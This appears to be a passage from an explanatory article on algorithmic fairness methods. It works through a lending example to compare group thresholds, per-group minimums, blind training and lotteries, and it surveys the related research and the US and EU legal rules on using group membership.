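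They then used group thresholds to correct a language model that detects stigmatising language. The FPR gap between gender-expansive patients and others fell from 15.8 points to 6.7, while accuracy stayed at about 83%. The reported accuracies match whole numbers of notes out of 151, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, it probably contained fewer than 30 non-stigmatising notes about gender-expansive patients, and reclassifying one of them would change the group's FPR by more than 3 points.

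## Who bears the cost, and may the system use group membership?

Two corrections can leave the same gap and nearly the same error rate but give loans to very different people. The lender can equalise its TPRs by approving more of B's repayers, refusing more of A's, or both. The table compares four ways of doing this with the current rule, with expected values for rules that involve a lottery.

| Rule | A's repayers approved, of 63 | B's repayers approved, of 37 | Defaulters approved, of 100 | Errors per 200 |
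|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 57 | 21 | 22 | 44 |
| Both TPRs at 90.5% | 57 | 33.5 | 44.3 | 53.8 |
| Both TPRs at 89.2% | 56.2 | 33 | 39.5 | 50.3 |
| Both TPRs at 71.4% | 45 | 26.4 | 22.1 | 50.7 |
| Both TPRs at 56.8% | 35.8 | 21 | 13 | 56.2 |

The last rule levels down, bringing A to B's current level. About 21 of A's repayers lose their loans and nobody in B gains one. A lender that has only a vendor's yes-or-no decisions to correct ends up with an even less accurate version of levelling down.

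The rules at 89.2% and 71.4% differ by less than half an error, so they score almost equally in the optimisation. But the choice matters to applicants, because 11 fewer of A's repayers and 7 fewer of B's get loans under the second rule. The optimiser would switch to that rule if a default cost the lender just 3% more than a missed repayer.

Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, object to comparing classifiers only by accuracy and fairness. They ask how much weight a planner would have to put on each person's welfare to make the same decisions as the classifier. Suppose two applicants have the same score, but a loan would do the poorer one twice as much good. A lender that ranks them equally implicitly gives the richer applicant's welfare twice the weight. Hu and Chen's proof covers linear classifiers and keeps the number of loans fixed.

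Extra loans can also harm the people who get them. Moving from the current rule to the one at 89.2% gives B 30 more loans, of which 18 end in default, and a default can ruin the borrower as well as cost the lender money.

### Is equality the right goal?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued in 2023 that methods for enforcing fairness often level down, and that developers should limit the harm to each group instead of equalising it. In cancer screening, for example, equalising the groups' true positive rates can mean missing more cancers in one group than the original model did. Two of the three restate the argument in *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024).

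Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, accept that equality can be a terrible goal. If ten people each need five units of food to survive and there are only 40 units, everyone dies if the food is shared equally. But they think critics and defenders of group fairness have both misread what the criteria are for. A theory of justice describes how benefits should ideally be distributed among individuals. Real systems always fall short of that, and a group criterion checks whether the shortfalls disproportionately affect one group. Someone can want that check without believing that equality is valuable in itself.

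On this view, the lender's ideal might be that everyone who would repay gets a loan. Its rule rejects 6 of the 63 people in group A who would repay and 16 of the 37 in group B, a difference that needs explaining even if the lender doesn't aim to make the groups equal. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge, though, that enforcing equality in the shortfalls from the ideal can still level down. A developer could therefore use equality to detect a problem and something else to correct it.

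### A minimum for each group

The TFCO team's remedy is to set a minimum for each group. For example, if one of four groups is much harder to classify than the others, Zaldivar would require at least 75% accuracy in every group instead of equal accuracy.

A minimum helps only if it applies to the right rate. The lender's current rule is already 81% accurate in A and 75% in B, so the 75% minimum for accuracy would change nothing and leave the TPR gap at 33.7 points. A minimum TPR of 80% would reduce the gap to 10.5 points. The lender would keep its decisions about A and approve 72% of the applicants in B's 0.4 row, for a total of 48.3 errors.

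The disagreement is mainly about whether that gap matters. Hertweck and colleagues suggest a minimum for people who think, for example, that serving 90% of every group is enough, even if one group reaches 100%. Anyone who sees the remaining difference as a sign of injustice should keep checking for equality.

Setting a minimum TPR for each group doesn't prevent every loss. The toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) supports such minimums, but warns that it can lower a group's TPR if this improves accuracy and the group stays above the minimum. Suppose the lender had also been approving A's 0.4 row, giving A a TPR of 96.8%. With a minimum of 80%, the most accurate rule would refuse that row and return A's TPR to 90.5%.

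*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which prevents levelling down. The lender could require that A's TPR stay at or above 90.5% and that B's be no more than 5 points lower. The fewest errors possible under both constraints is 49.3, the same as with the 5-point limit alone. An earlier attempt to combine that limit with a "not worse off" constraint failed because the baseline was accuracy. A TPR baseline works because the lender can raise B's TPR by accepting more defaults.

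All of this assumes the lender can make more loans. If it has money for only 100, which is what it lends now, every extra loan to B is one fewer for A. Goethals and colleagues prove that raising the worst-off group as far as possible under such a cap leads to equality, as long as approving more of a group reduces the harm to it. The lender could get both TPRs to 74.7%, with 50.6 errors. The number of approved repayers would fall from 57 to 47 in A and rise from 21 to 27.6 in B. They don't count this as levelling down, since the loans A loses go to B. It would be levelling down if the lender left some of the money unspent to make the rates equal.

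### Who loses in practice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured who gains and loses from eight fairness methods. These included reweighting and post-processing for equalised odds, but not TFCO. They used five tabular datasets and four types of model, giving 32 tasks with one sensitive attribute, and ran every method 20 times on each task. The table shows average true positive rates over the 32 tasks for the traditionally privileged group and the other group.

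| Method | Privileged group's TPR | Other group's TPR |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighting | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 66.0% | 63.1% |

Reweighting significantly lowered the privileged group's TPR in 20 tasks and raised the other group's in 18. Post-processing lowered the privileged group's TPR in 19 tasks and raised the other group's in only 14, and almost two-thirds of the average narrowing of the gap came from the privileged group's loss. Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum. Earlier findings on images and text were worse, as fairness methods often harmed the better-off group without helping the other. A likely reason for the difference is that the image networks had memorised their training data, whereas the corrected tabular models still got an average of 9% of their training examples wrong.

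When two attributes divided people into four groups, the most privileged group usually lost and the least privileged gained. The second most privileged group gained about as often as it lost, so comparing only two groups can hide much of this variation.

The researchers also tried applying one method, MirrorFair, only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to everybody, this gave the privileged group a higher TPR in 16 of the 32 tasks and left the unprivileged group's TPR unchanged in 31. Accuracy was similar in 28. But the gap in approval rates, a fairness metric, was larger in 16. A developer who judges methods only by that gap would reject a version that benefits one group without harming the other. The approach also requires the system to know each person's group.

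### What it costs not to know the group

Of the three approaches, only group thresholds need the applicant's group at every decision, although all three need it to check the result.

If the score is the only input, a lender that doesn't know applicants' groups makes more errors when it meets the 5-point limit. It could approve everyone who scores 0.4 or more and 35% of the 60 people who score 0.1, only 6 of whom would repay. The error rate would be 34.3%, compared with 24.7% when the lender knows the group. Even the more accurate blind rule described earlier, which turns away some of the best applicants, has an error rate of 27.3%.

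Real models have more inputs, and some of these correlate with group membership. Suppose that 80% of B and 20% of A live in a certain district, and that address does not help predict repayment once the score is known. Among people who score 0.4, the lender could approve only those who live in the district. The gap falls to 9 points with 49.2 errors, and the rule does not use group membership as an input. However, 6 of the 30 people in B who score 0.4 live elsewhere and are still refused, while 2 people in A with the same score get loans because of their address.

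### The case against blind correction

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that group-blind training works through proxies for group membership. They simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past employer had hired purely on experience. On average, men had 11 years of experience and women had 5, and women had longer hair. They then used the constrained method by Zafar and colleagues to train a model to equalise hiring rates without sex as an input. The model learned to favour long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted long-haired men whom the employer would have rejected.

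Hair length is an obviously absurd criterion, so the researchers repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. The programme had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, and the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections in the data. The other inputs predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, of the 43 people the constrained model newly rejected, 5 were women whose records resembled those of male applicants.

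Their theoretical argument builds on the proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that group thresholds are the most accurate way to equalise approval rates. A blind rule that approves the same share of each group can be at most as accurate. If the inputs reveal the group completely, a flexible blind model can copy the group thresholds exactly, but it is then using group membership indirectly. Developers would also have a reason to collect inputs that predict only the group.

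On census income data, women's rate of positive predictions was 31% of men's without a correction, 29% with blind constrained training and 53% with group thresholds at the same accuracy. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of thresholds, because the constrained method was an approximation that often couldn't reach its target. The theorem assumes that the true probabilities are known, and it concerns approval rates, not true positive rates.

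*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a concern about incentives. A gender-blind admissions model may reward applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalise those in machine learning. A woman would then be worse off for entering a male-dominated subfield.

### The case for blindness

The main argument for a blind rule is that two people with identical files get identical answers. With group thresholds, the lender refuses someone in A who scores 0.4 and approves someone in B with the same score, although both have a 40% chance of repaying. Lipton and colleagues themselves accept that people may see this as discrimination in some settings. With a blind system, the lender also doesn't have to ask applicants for their race or religion, or store that information where someone could misuse it, and nobody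 can gain by misreporting their group.

These are good reasons to leave the group out of an ordinary model, but they are weaker for a constrained blind model, because the constraint pushes training to use the district for what it reveals about the group. In the loan example, a blind rule has to accept the 33.7-point gap, lose a lot of accuracy to reduce it, or find a proxy. If the law allows the lender to use the group, using it openly is more accurate and easier to explain. The lender can also guarantee that everyone in B who would have got a loan under the old rule will still get one, which a blind rule can't do.

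### Is a lottery fair?

A lottery can either reduce or increase how arbitrary the outcome is. Under exact equal opportunity, the lottery in A's 0.6 row removes only the last 1.3 points of the TPR gap and benefits nobody in B. Fairlearn warns that the randomised thresholds in its tool can level down in this way.

Equalised odds is harder to defend because the lender ignores relevant evidence, the scores of some people in A, and decides their applications at random. As a result, an applicant in A who scores 0.9 has about a 5% chance of refusal, and one who scores 0.1 has about a 4% chance of approval.

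A lottery makes more sense when there are too few loans for people with equal claims. Under the cap of 100, the fairest rule can approve only 55% of the people in B's 0.4 row, and the lender has no information that distinguishes them. Drawing lots gives each of them the same chance, which is better than choosing by surname or time of application.

Equal group rates don't in general give individuals equal chances. Castro and Loi make this point in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* about the philosopher John Broome's principle of fairness, which here would require equal chances for individuals. When both TPRs are 89.2%, a repayer in B who scores 0.4 is certain to get a loan and one who scores 0.1 is certain not to. Under the cap, someone in A who scores 0.6 has a 17% chance, compared with 55% for someone in B who scores 0.4. A lottery can give everyone within a row the same odds, but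 it doesn't determine whether people in the two rows deserve different odds.

### What the law allows

According to Fairlearn, a system that sets separate thresholds for each group could count as disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, whereas disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more without adequate justification.

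US employment law has the clearest rule on using group membership. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out group thresholds on a hiring test, but it is less clear whether the ban covers a model that used group labels only in training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam after seeing the results by race, but it did not bar employers from designing a fair test in advance. Lipton and colleagues see using group labels only in training as a form of such design, but doubt that a model which reconstructs the group from proxies should have a better legal standing than one that uses group membership directly.

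The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, bar US lenders from considering race, sex and other protected characteristics when they evaluate an applicant, with a limited exception for age. Regulation B also generally stops lenders from asking about race, religion, national origin or sex, although there are exceptions, including for mortgages and voluntary self-tests. A lender may therefore have no group labels even for training. It can estimate them from names and addresses, but some of the labels will be wrong. Lenders must also give refused applicants specific reasons, which would be awkward if a randomised classifier had decided the outcome by chance.

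Federal policy has moved away from disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed agencies to give such cases low priority and to look for ways to remove the liability from their rules. An order can't repeal a statute, so the disparate-impact provisions of federal employment law remained in place and workers could still sue. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. The change in policy reduces the legal pressure to narrow gaps between groups, but it doesn't make group-specific thresholds legally safer, because the bans on disparate treatment still apply.

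The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why it was needed and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Sex and age aren't in this category, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

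These conditions seem to suit reweighting and constrained training better than group thresholds, which need the group label for as long as the system is in use. Permission to process the data doesn't make it lawful to treat applicants differently because of it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems and postponing the Act's high-risk obligations, which were due to start applying in August 2026. A lender should check the status of this proposal and the American one before choosing a method.
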